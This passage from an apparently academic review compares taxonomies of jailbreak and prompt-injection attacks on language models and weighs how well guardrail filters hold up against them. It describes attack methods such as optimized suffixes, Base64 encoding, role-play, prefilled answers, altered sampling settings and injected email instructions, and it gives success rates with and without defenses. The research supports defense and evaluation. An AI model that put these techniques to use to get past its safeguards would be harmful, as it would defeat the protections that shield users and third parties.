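The most direct problem with pooling jailbreaks and prompt injections is that success rates stop being comparable. Suppose 10% of jailbreaks and 60% of prompt injections succeed against the email assistant. A tester who tries 80 jailbreaks and 20 injections will record 8 + 12 = 20 successes, a rate of 20%. With 20 jailbreaks and 80 injections, the same assistant has 2 + 48 = 50 successes, a rate of 50%. If a survey reports either figure as the assistant's "attack success rate", the number mostly reflects the tester's choice of attacks.

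A judge that sees only the model's output can also miss a successful attack. When Wang and colleagues test guardrails, they give GPT-4o a harmful goal and the model's output, and count a success only if the output gets the top score for harmfulness and detail. This is reasonable for a scam letter. But if the assistant forwards a user's mail and then writes a polite summary of her inbox, the text contains nothing harmful for the judge to detect. The tester has to check whether the assistant sent the mail, which is easier to decide than whether a piece of writing is harmful.

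A merged category can also make a defense appear to cover an attack it was never built to stop. Many guardrails look for harmful content, which a prompt injection need not contain. In one example that Willison collected in 2023, Goodside hid text in an apparently blank image. When he asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, about the image, its answer mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop. That remark is harmless, so a content filter would not be expected to block it. The email case is harder because a request to forward some messages is legitimate from the user but an attack from a stranger, so the filter would have to identify who wrote it.

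Wang and colleagues tested how well jailbreak guardrails work against prompt injection. They gave 203 prompt injections from a public dataset to guardrails that are themselves language models. They were first concerned that an injection might make a guardrail abandon its safety check and follow the attacker's instructions, but the guardrails kept assessing each input as designed. However, the guardrails let many of the injections through, and Wang and colleagues call their ability to filter them "modest at best".

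That result fits the view that the two attacks need different defenses, though the evidence is fairly weak. The test used one dataset and measured only what share of the injections got past the guardrail, not how many would have worked on the model behind it. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary user prompts, but not on emails or documents that happen to contain instructions. They conclude that guardrails should detect both kinds of attack, though limiting what the assistant can do may take less work.

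Willison's November 2025 post discusses a rule from Meta that takes the second approach. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three, so under Meta's rule a person would have to supervise it. Willison likes the rule but objects that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things can do damage even without private data. A person who approved each of the email assistant's outgoing messages could stop the forwarding. The same check wouldn't stop the scam letter, because the person approving it would be the user who asked for it.

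Backdoors need different defenses from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) so that developers can check that nobody has swapped the data, and that researchers look inside the model for signs of a trigger. A survey that treats backdoors as a type of jailbreak and reviews only prompt filters omits the defenses most likely to help.

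### The case for merging

The best reason to treat jailbreaks and prompt injection together is that attackers can use the same techniques for both. Nasr and colleagues tested defenses against each with adaptive attacks, using the same general methods, such as reinforcement learning and automated search, and both kinds of defense failed. Willison reports that they also ran a competition in which 500 people attacked defended systems for a share of $20,000 and together beat every defense. A team that can test for jailbreaks could probably test for injections with much the same tools.

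This supports covering the attacks' methods in one chapter, but not listing their success rates in one column, because attacks that use the same method can have different goals, and each needs its own judge.

Supporters of merging can also point to Vassilev and colleagues, who explain that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this. But the argument covers prompt injection much better than it covers jailbreaks, and fixing either problem completely would leave most of the other. An email assistant that could always tell its user's instructions from the contents of her mail would ignore instructions in a stranger's email. Its user could still talk it into writing a scam letter, because that request really is an instruction from the user. An assistant that never produced harmful content under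 any wording could still obey a stranger's email telling it to forward the user's mail.

Willison reports on research into "role confusion", in which a model misjudges who wrote a piece of text, partly because of its style. In one example, a user asks for help making a drug and includes a made-up policy that permits it, and the model can treat the policy as genuine. This is a jailbreak, but it depends on the same mistake about authority as a prompt injection. Rewording the attack text so that it no longer resembled what the model expected from a trusted role reduced average success from 61% to 10%. Better separation of roles might therefore stop some jailbreaks too, but not those in which the user disguises the request without claiming any authority.

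The last argument is that agents face both attacks at once, so a company that deploys one has to defend against both. That is true, and agents do strain the categories. In August 2026 Willison wrote about an attack on a coding agent that ended with malware running on the machine. A reader objected that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website involved. Willison agreed and called it a confused environment attack instead. A broader label would have covered the case without dispute, but it would also have hidden the most useful fact, that a defense against malicious instructions would have had nothing to detect.

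The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists a class of attack more than once when it can serve several goals, so prompt injection appears under disrupted service, corrupted output and stolen data. Surveys could adopt a similar compromise by describing a shared technique once and reporting its success separately for each goal.

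## How surveys classify jailbreak attacks

Surveys classify jailbreak attacks by how much of the model the attacker can see, by how the attacker produces the prompt, by the weakness that lets the prompt work, or by the kind of system under attack. Most readers look up an attack under its category, so the choice of categories affects which attacks they compare and which defenses they consider.

### Sorting by access

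Yi and colleagues first divide attacks into white-box and black-box, according to the attacker's access to the model, and then divide each group into three types. Among white-box attacks, a gradient-based attack uses the model's gradients to tune a string of text, usually a suffix that follows the harmful request. A logits-based attack uses the scores the model gives to possible next words, or changes how the software picks among them. A fine-tuning attack retrains the model.

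Among black-box attacks, template completion puts the request inside a ready-made frame, such as a story, a series of examples or a piece of code. Prompt rewriting encodes the request in a cipher, translates it into a rare language, or rewords it with a genetic algorithm, which makes many variants of a text, keeps the best and varies those again. LLM-based generation uses a second language model to write the prompts.

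White-box attacks also concern companies that keep their weights private and return only text, because jailbreaks can transfer between models, as attacks on image classifiers do. Yi and colleagues report that suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the pioneering gradient-based method, also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, even though the attackers didn't have those models' weights.

Yi and colleagues divide attacks by access to the model, but some of their subclasses are based on a claimed weakness of the model instead. They group ciphers, rare languages and genetic algorithms, which have no method in common, because all three can produce text of a kind that is scarce in the training data.

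### Sorting by how the attacker produces the prompt

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, built a taxonomy in order to test attacks side by side, and later published the work under the name JailbreakRadar. They look at whether the attacker changes the original question and, if so, how the attacker produces the new text. This gives six categories:

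- **Human-based:** the attacker copies a handwritten jailbreak from the internet.
- **Obfuscation-based:** the attacker encodes the question, translates it or splits it up.
- **Heuristic-based:** a program makes random or evolutionary changes to existing jailbreaks and keeps the ones that do best.
- **Feedback-based:** a program revises the prompt in response to a signal, such as a gradient or a judge's score.
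- **Fine-tuning-based:** the attacker trains a separate language model to write jailbreaks.
- **Parameter-based:** the attacker sends the plain question and changes the settings that control how the model picks its words.

The heuristic and feedback categories are hard to tell apart, because a genetic algorithm also responds to scores. Chu and colleagues separate them partly by their starting point. Heuristic methods search a larger space and need handwritten jailbreaks, called seeds, to narrow it down, while feedback methods rely on seeds less. Yi and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for attacks that retrain the target model, while Chu and colleagues use it for attacks that train the attacker's own model. MasterKey, which trains a model to rewrite jailbreaks, is therefore a fine-tuning attack in Chu and colleagues' scheme and LLM-based generation in Yi and colleagues' scheme.

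Peng and colleagues write that they follow this approach, and their 2026 version also has six families, but only some describe how an attacker produces a prompt. The "human-crafted semantic" and "optimization-based" families do, and the "autonomous agent-driven" family, in which an AI system finds and carries out the jailbreak, arguably does too. "Model-exploiting" attacks tamper with the model's training or internal workings. "Cross-modal and cross-lingual" describes the form of the input, and "reasoning-exploiting" describes a weakness in the model, which is that an attacker can interfere with the step-by-step reasoning it produces before it answers. One attack can easily fit three of these families.

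### Sorting by weakness

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into four categories by why the model's safety training fails. In *mismatched generalization*, the request takes a form that the model learned to read in pretraining but that safety training did not cover. In *competing objectives*, the prompt puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be harmless. In *adversarial robustness*, small changes to the input have a large effect on the output, as with image classifiers. *Mixed attacks* combine two or more of these.

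Peláez-González and colleagues subdivide the categories with defenses in mind. Mismatched generalization can concern the input or the output. A filter can look for unusual text in the input before the model answers. But an input filter has nothing unusual to find if the attacker controls how the model generates its answer, so the provider has to withhold the features that allow this. For text attacks on robustness, they group methods by access, by whether they reword the request or add new text, and by whether the result is readable. They record the search method but don't group by it, because a defender can do less about it.

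### Sorting by system, and using several labels at once

Shayegani and colleagues describe each attack by five properties: the structure of the target, the point where the malicious input enters, the attacker's access, the type of attack and the goal. The last four make up the threat model. But the survey's chapters follow only the structure of the target. The part on jailbreaks is in roughly historical order, from early improvised prompts to automated ones.

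This arrangement suits someone building a product out of several parts. In one example from Shayegani and colleagues, a seller hides text on a product page to make a shopping assistant recommend the product, so the assistant's designer needs to know that attacks can come through web pages. They also include a middle level of access, in which the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights, or knows the weights as they were before fine-tuning. Many companies adapt an open-weight model and keep the result private, so their attackers start out knowing the original weights but not the adapted ones.

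In 2026 Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, gave up on putting each attack in one place. They collected 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers and labeled each method twice, once for the weakness it uses and once for how an attacker carries it out. The technical labels cover four weaknesses, two from training and two from the way a model generates text:

- **Out-of-distribution:** the request is in a language or format that was rare in the training data.
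- **Implicit pattern:** the prompt sets off a human habit the model has learned, such as staying in a role or deferring to authority.
- **Attention dilution:** other material draws the model's attention away from the harmful part.
- **Prefix dependency:** a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, because it doesn't go back and reassess what it has written.

The operational labels record whether the attacker queries the model once, over several rounds, or in parallel, and whether the prompt reads like natural language. They also record which models the attack needs or targets and what it uses other language models for.

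Zhou and colleagues put each weakness in mathematical terms. For attention dilution they use two ratios. With $x$ as the original request, $T(x)$ as the attacker's version and $A$ as the attention the model gives to each part of the text, these are

$$\frac{|T(x)|}{|x|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_{\text{distracting}} A}{\sum_{\text{harmful}} A}$$

The first ratio is easy to compute. In the test by Chu and colleagues, plain questions averaged about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) and handwritten jailbreaks about 677, roughly 46 times as long. The second ratio requires access to the model's internals. Zhou and colleagues concede that some other quantities in their formulas can't yet be measured directly, so they assigned the labels by judgment. Each of the three authors labeled every attack separately, and then they settled their disagreements.

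Zhou and colleagues gave each attack several labels, so they could check which labels tend to occur together. Across the 43 methods, white-box prefix attacks were positively correlated with unnatural text (0.57) and negatively correlated with closed-source targets (−0.53). A third clear correlation was between attacks that search for a working behavioral pattern and repeated rounds of querying (0.57). The second correlation is almost true by definition, because an attack that computes gradients needs the model's weights, which providers of closed models don't release. Zhou and colleagues also warn that many attacks are variations on a few influential ones, so the 43 methods aren't independent and all three correlations are less informative than they look.

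They justify their scheme by arguing that earlier surveys classified how attacks work and neglected why. That is a fair description of the surveys by Yi and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, but their own comparison with related work doesn't mention Peláez-González and colleagues, who a year earlier had sorted attacks by the weakness they exploit.

### Five attacks in four schemes

The table shows where four of the schemes place five common classes of attack. An "attacker model" is a language model that writes or improves the prompts. In "gradual escalation", a conversation begins harmlessly and moves toward the forbidden request over several turns.

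| Attack | Yi and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Peláez-González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | White-box, gradient-based | Feedback-based | Optimization-based | Adversarial robustness |
| Role-play | Black-box, template completion | Human-based | Human-crafted semantic | Competing objectives |
| Translation into a rare language | Black-box, prompt rewriting | Obfuscation-based | Cross-modal and cross-lingual | Mismatched generalization |
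| Attacker model | Black-box, LLM-based generation | Feedback-based, or fine-tuning-based if the attacker trains the model | Optimization-based or autonomous agent-driven | Competing objectives or adversarial robustness |
| Gradual escalation | No class | No class | Human-crafted semantic | No class |

The surveys' classification schemes agree most about optimized suffixes. They name the category differently, but each groups the attack with other automated searches for a string that jailbreaks the model. They agree nearly as much about handwritten role-play, but they disagree when a program writes the role. In persona modulation, an assistant model searches for a character that the target model will play and writes the prompt for it. Yi and colleagues therefore classify the attack as LLM-based generation, while Peng and colleagues classify it as human-crafted.

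None of the schemes gives translation its own category, and they differ on what they group it with. Yi et al., Chu et al. and Peláez-González et al. put it with ciphers and encodings, which makes sense if the model can read text in these forms but its safety training didn't include them. Peng et al. list ciphers as human-crafted attacks and group translation with attacks that use images.

The categories overlap most for attacks such as PAIR, in which an attacker model writes the prompts. Chu and colleagues describe another such attack, TAP, as similar to PAIR with an extra step that discards weak candidates early, but Peláez-González and colleagues put PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under adversarial robustness. Either category is defensible, because the attacker model may invent a pretext that appeals to helpfulness or may try rewordings until one works. The same program can do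 both in a single run, so its category depends on which prompts it happens to write.

Only Peng and colleagues have an entry for gradual escalation, with a method called Crescendo as the main example. The closest method in the survey by Yi and colleagues is a multi-step prompt for extracting personal information, which they classify under template completion. The 43 methods listed by Zhou and colleagues don't include Crescendo either. Their "iterative" label is broader than gradual escalation, because it also covers an attacker who tries one prompt after another without building up a conversation.

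### Whether the categories exclude one another

A category system is exclusive if each attack belongs in exactly one category. Surveys disagree on how to classify attacks even by access, which should be exclusive because an attack either needs the model's internals or doesn't. For example, Yi and colleagues list AutoDAN as black-box, while Chu and colleagues and Peláez-González and colleagues list it as white-box. (Two methods have this name; this one uses a genetic algorithm.) Peng and colleagues put it under gradient-based token optimization, although their entry describes a genetic algorithm.

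Yi and colleagues list AutoDAN as black-box, which is probably wrong by their own rules. They explain that AutoDAN ranks its variants by the probability the model assigns to the response the attacker wants, and elsewhere they count access to such probabilities as white-box. They treat another attack, which Chu and colleagues call LAA, as white-box by grouping it with the gradient-based attacks. But LAA tunes a suffix by random search, which needs no gradients, and Chu and colleagues call it black-box. As a result, AutoDAN is only on Yi and colleagues' black-box list, and LAA is only on Chu and colleagues' list.

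Peláez-González and colleagues make their categories nominally exclusive by including a mixed category, which holds ten of the text attacks they review, including LAA. They call mixed attacks the most persistent threat because a defense against one weakness doesn't stop an attack that uses another. The mixed category is also the least informative, although a table in the paper breaks the ten attacks down into their components.

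Peng and colleagues admit that the most dangerous attacks increasingly combine families. Their example is "investigator agents", which are trained with reinforcement learning to produce attacks that resemble handwritten ones. These attacks are agent-driven, optimization-based and semantic.

Zhou and colleagues don't try to make their categories mutually exclusive. A count of the rows in their table shows that 31 of the 43 methods have two or more of the four weakness labels. The implicit-pattern label applies to 34 methods, so it does little to tell attacks apart. Some labels also depend on how the attack is tested. AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write suffixes, counts as learning-based when it gets one try and as both learning-based and search-based when it gets ten.

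The two weakness-based schemes also disagree with each other about why some attacks work, such as those that have the model tell one story inside another. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to competing objectives, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to attention dilution alone. A dispute about access can be settled by reading the original paper, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle this one. Surveys should therefore present weakness-based categories as hypotheses.

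### Whether there is room for new attacks

Yi and colleagues first divide attacks by the level of access they require, and Chu and colleagues by whether they change the question. Every attack fits somewhere in these top-level divisions, but the lower levels may lack a suitable category for a new attack. For example, a reasoning model might hold a long conversation with its target and gradually talk it into complying. Yi and colleagues could correctly classify this as LLM-based generation, but that label would leave out the conversation, which is the new part.

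Peng and colleagues add a separate family for the same attack. They report a study in which reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbroke other models in multi-turn conversations with an overall success rate of 97%. They also report that an attack on the reasoning process cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% on several reasoning models. Separate families make these developments easy to find but create more overlap. For example, Chain-of-Lure, which leads its target through a chain of story-based questions, is listed under reasoning-exploiting attacks but would fit just as well with the handwritten escalation attacks.

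Schemes that classify attacks by the weakness they exploit can be better at handling new methods, because a new method may use an old weakness. Zhou and colleagues argue that their scheme can help developers anticipate attacks, and they point to kinds of rare input that researchers have barely tested. However, they built it around text-only models that use the transformer, today's dominant design, and they accept that other designs may have weaknesses it doesn't cover.

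### Whether the category predicts which defense works

Chu and colleagues have the best evidence on this, which matters most to developers. They wrote 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 types of violation drawn from five companies' usage policies. They tested the questions on eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, using each of 17 attacks. Then they added eight defenses, one at a time and then all together. One defense reminds the model of its responsibilities. The others are filters, including a general moderation filter, a perplexity filter (which blocks text that a language model finds improbable) and Prompt Guard, a small classifier that detects jailbreaks.

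Their success rates need careful interpretation because the models gave the requested answer to 41% of the questions on average even without an attack. They rarely refused some of the 16 types of question, and answered 86% of those about political activities. Simple encoding and translation attacks did worse overall than asking directly, mostly because weaker models couldn't understand the encoded or translated text. Translation succeeded more than 75% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but less than 25% on every other model.

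The next table gives average success rates for ten of the attacks, before and after all eight defenses. The figures for AutoDAN, GCG, COLD and AdvPrompter come from the five open-weight models, and the others come from all eight models.

| Attack | Category | Needs a seed | No added defense | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Heuristic-based | Yes | 85% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Heuristic-based | Yes | 70% | 0% |
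| GPTFuzz | Heuristic-based | Yes | 55% | 0% |
| MasterKey | Fine-tuning-based | Yes | 52% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | Fine-tuning-based | No | 34% | 4% |
| GCG | Feedback-based | No | 57% | 2% |
| COLD | Feedback-based | No | 45% | 17% |
| PAIR | Feedback-based | No | 61% | 17% |
| TAP | Feedback-based | No | 64% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Obfuscation-based | No | 62% | 34% |

The success rate of every attack that starts from a seed fell to zero, including LAA, the strongest attack without defenses. Prompt Guard alone accounted for most of the drop. It reduced nearly all the handwritten and seed-based attacks to about zero but left TAP at 59% and DrAttack, which splits a question into harmless-looking pieces, at 55%. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. Prompts derived from the same few handwritten jailbreaks resemble one another and are long, with averages above 300 tokens, so a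 filter can recognize them more easily than prompts written from scratch.

They name GCG as the exception because it needs no seed but still failed. Its suffixes are mostly gibberish, so a perplexity filter catches them. AdvPrompter also looks like an exception, though it was weak to begin with.

Chu and colleagues' taxonomy has six categories and a separate column for whether an attack needs a seed. That column predicted the outcome better than the categories did. The feedback-based attacks ended anywhere from 2% to 19%. Among the obfuscation-based attacks, DrAttack ended at 34% and the other three at 5% or less. The heuristic category did predict failure, but Chu and colleagues define it partly by the use of seeds.

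The other schemes fit these results no better. Yi and colleagues class both GPTFuzz and DrAttack as prompt rewriting, but the defenses stopped one completely and left the other at 34%. Peláez-González and colleagues give TAP and MasterKey identical entries for access, type of change, readability and search method, but the defenses left TAP at 19% and MasterKey at zero. Zhou and colleagues give GCG and COLD the same weaknesses and mark both as unnatural text, but COLD did much better against the defenses. They also match each weakness to suitable defenses, such as training in more languages for out-of-distribution attacks, but they present this as a sketch and haven't tested it.

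Peng and colleagues make a prediction about optimization-based attacks as a family that conflicts with their own text. They write that these attacks, which include AutoDAN, need at least partial access to the model's internals and produce text that perplexity filters can detect. A few pages earlier, they say AutoDAN gets past such filters and describe PAIR, from the same family, as black-box.

The finding about seeds has several limitations. It rests on four automated attacks and three handwritten ones. The code for one of the automated attacks, MasterKey, was unavailable, so Chu and colleagues substituted a handwritten jailbreak combined with a template from the original paper. They don't describe adapting the attacks to the defenses, and an attacker who knew that a filter recognized old jailbreaks could start from new ones. They also didn't measure how many harmless prompts the eight defenses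 would block when used together. The models are now old; the newest was Llama 3.1.

The finding also seems to apply more to filters than to safety training. Chu and colleagues repeated their black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks. After OpenAI updated the model in February 2024, the handwritten attacks and most of the obfuscation attacks became much less effective. GPTFuzz, which depends on seeds, stayed about as effective as before, as did PAIR and TAP. Seeds make a prompt easier for a separate classifier to recognize, but the updated model still answered many of GPTFuzz's mutated prompts.

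One category clearly suggests a defense. A parameter-based attack sends the plain question and changes only the generation settings, so a filter for jailbreak prompts can't detect it. Chu and colleagues exclude this attack from their defense results. Peláez-González and colleagues, who class it as a mismatch in the output, recommend that providers not expose such settings. They add that nobody can enforce this restriction once the weights are public.

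### What each scheme is good for

Yi and colleagues divide attacks by the attacker's access to the model, which is a sensible start for a threat model as long as the reader counts transferable suffixes as black-box attacks. The survey by Shayegani and colleagues is more useful to someone designing a whole application who wants to find where hostile text or images can get in.

A team choosing attacks for a test should probably take some from each of Chu and colleagues' categories, because these correspond to programs and prompts the team can run. The team would have to add gradual escalation separately. The survey by Peng and colleagues is good for finding recent kinds of attack, but its families overlap too much for counting attacks or comparing averages.

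Peláez-González and colleagues' scheme suits safety trainers because it turns a list of attacks into a list of possible gaps in the training data. Safety trainers would need to check each suspected gap by filling it and running the attack again. For a database of attacks, Zhou and colleagues' multiple labels are the best format, since users can search by whichever property matters. Their table already records whether a prompt reads naturally, which helps predict whether a perplexity filter will catch it. It needs another column for whether the attack starts from a known jailbreak.

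## What surveys say jailbreaks reveal about safety training

A taxonomy that sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit needs a theory of where safety training is weak. Most surveys that offer such a theory take it from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two ways safety training fails. Other researchers have explained jailbreaks by the mathematics of prompting, the first few words of a response, and what happens inside the model.

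### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. Wei and colleagues use the term *competing objectives* for cases where an attacker sets these aims against each other, so that the model can refuse only by predicting text badly or failing to follow instructions. In one class of attack, the user asks for a response that opens in an agreeable tone. Developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless, so the model follows it. Text that opens by agreeing rarely goes on to refuse, so next-word prediction then favors an answer.

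*Mismatched generalization* occurs because a model learns in pretraining to read many kinds of text that its safety training doesn't cover. The main example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it, but OpenAI had probably never trained the model to refuse requests in Base64.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including an unaltered request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pre-release tests, so the companies had a chance to train against them. The best method, which combined several simple attacks, worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On every model, each request succeeded with at least one method. They then tried the top three methods on 317 requests they hadn't seen while designing the attacks, and at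 least one of the three worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Those totals show that the attacks worked, but the evidence about why comes from smaller comparisons in which Wei and colleagues changed one detail. With GPT-4, asking for an agreeable opening worked on seven of the 32 requests (22%), while asking for a neutral greeting worked on two (6%). Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight (25%), and reversing those rules worked on none. These differences are in the expected direction, but the counts are small. Neither opening worked on Claude, so the comparison on Claude gives no evidence about the cause.

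The comparison between models is better evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't decode Base64, and it gave a harmful answer to only 3% of the encoded requests, against 34% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had acquired a weakness along with the ability to decode Base64. Claude refused every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, so its training had apparently taught it to recognize the role-play rather than the harm.

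Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't resolve the conflict between training objectives or close the gaps in what safety training covers. The conflict is built in because developers typically penalize a model during safety training for drifting too far from its pretrained version. The gaps remain because a larger model can handle more kinds of text that safety training would have to cover. The researchers concede that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models or training data.

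Mismatched generalization is fairly easy to test. A developer could add requests in a new encoding to the safety training and measure whether the model refuses more of them. If it doesn't, missing coverage wasn't the cause. Competing objectives are harder to test because almost any persuasive prompt appeals to helpfulness. The tester would have to change the conflict between helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, is one way to do this. If competing objectives explain role-play jailbreaks, a model trained with that reward should resist them better than a matched model whose reward adds the two scores.

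### What surveys did with the two failure modes

Wei and colleagues presented the two failure modes as hypotheses, but later surveys often drop that qualification. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), which covers models that take images, states that jailbreaks stem from these failure modes and goes straight on to examples.

Peláez-González and colleagues define the weaknesses more carefully and add a third. They imagine scoring every possible response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for harmfulness, then define each weakness as a region of text. Competing objectives are the region where responses are both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization is the part of the pretraining text that the safety data doesn't cover. *Lack of robustness* is a region of harmful text where the safety data has some examples, but too few, so a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

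This is a clearer picture than the original pair, but the boundary between the last two regions is a matter of degree, and Peláez-González and colleagues don't specify how many examples count as coverage. They also assign published attacks to regions by reading how each attack works, without measuring the regions, which leaves room for disagreement. For example, when an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, they attribute the result to mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues use competing objectives to explain a very similar attack, in which the user only asks the model to begin that way. Both explanations fit, and sorting more attacks wouldn't settle which is right. Peláez-González and colleagues list as a lesson of their taxonomy that gaps in alignment are "structural, not accidental", but that follows from how they defined the regions, and they ran no experiment that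 could have contradicted it.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets out to test mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually. But combined attacks can succeed because of either mismatched generalization or competing objectives, so a success wouldn't show which was responsible. The strongest attacks in *Jailbroken* used both failure modes at once.

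### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Better coverage wouldn't be enough if safety training only makes harmful behavior rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a prompt can always bring such behavior back. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, and treat the model's distribution over text, $\mathbb{P}$, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

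$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The weight $\alpha$ is above zero, so training has reduced the behavior without removing it.
2. Whatever the prompt, the average score of the ill-behaved part is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
3. The two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the ill-behaved part, each new sentence is on average more probable under that part than under the other, by more than $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

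For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then a prompt after which the model's next sentence has an average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The number of sentences this takes is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof works like Bayesian updating. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved part against the well-behaved part are

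$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies these odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so they grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Reducing $\alpha$ therefore helps very little. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at about 20 for one behavior of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. At that value, making the behavior a million times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by only about 0.7 sentences (13.8/20). Opening the conversation with a passage of good behavior lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the passage's length, while picking the best of $n$ responses adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences.

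Anyone can write a distribution as a mixture of two parts, so the argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly as the ill-behaved part and the original as the well-behaved part. Prompts drawn from the fine-tuned copy changed the original's behavior within a few sentences, close to their estimate of about three. But they tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model that becomes disagreeable won't necessarily give dangerous instructions when asked.

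They also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the version of Llama 2 without safety training. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior, and so easier to bring back with a prompt.

Experiments can show that the theorem's assumptions don't hold for real models. The guarantee would fail if the gap between the two parts shrank quickly as a prompt grew longer, though Wolf and colleagues show that it still holds if the gap shrinks slowly. A researcher could also train a series of models in which the behavior is progressively rarer, and check whether the required prompt length grows as slowly as the formula implies.

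The theorem explains fewer jailbreaks than the paper's title suggests. It guarantees that a prompt made of text typical of the bad behavior can elicit that behavior, so it applies far better to a prompt that piles up examples of a nasty character than to one that adds a string of gibberish. It covers only the model, so a guardrail could still block the output. Wolf and colleagues go too far in describing the ChatGPT jailbreaks of the time as a large-scale experimental demonstration of their result. Those jailbreaks are consistent with the theorem, but nobody had measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for the models involved.

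### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation and test it more directly in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and call this *shallow safety alignment*. A model that gets past those tokens without refusing continues much as it would have without safety training.

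Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with one of two stock phrases for 96% of the 330 harmful requests in their test set. They then supplied a refusal phrase as the start of each response from the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The rate for a base model from Google's Gemma family fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by training it to do little more than begin its responses with a refusal.

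To check whether developers had in effect done this, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions of each model token by token on harmful answers. At position $k$ they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When a harmful answer had already begun, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

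Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data leads to this result. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. Two later papers attribute the result to the learning process itself. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces it to training signals that are concentrated in the early tokens and fade later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the later words of a refusal teach the model little because they follow predictably from the earlier ones. It also argues that attackers can disrupt a response at later points, so protecting only the opening would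 not be enough.

If shallow safety training causes jailbreaks, deeper training should prevent them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, many of which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The table gives the success rates of three kinds of attack before and after this fine-tuning.

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 to 40 tokens of the answer | Harmful HEx-PHI | 42–57% | 3–5% |
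| Attacker changes the sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Attacker changes the sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
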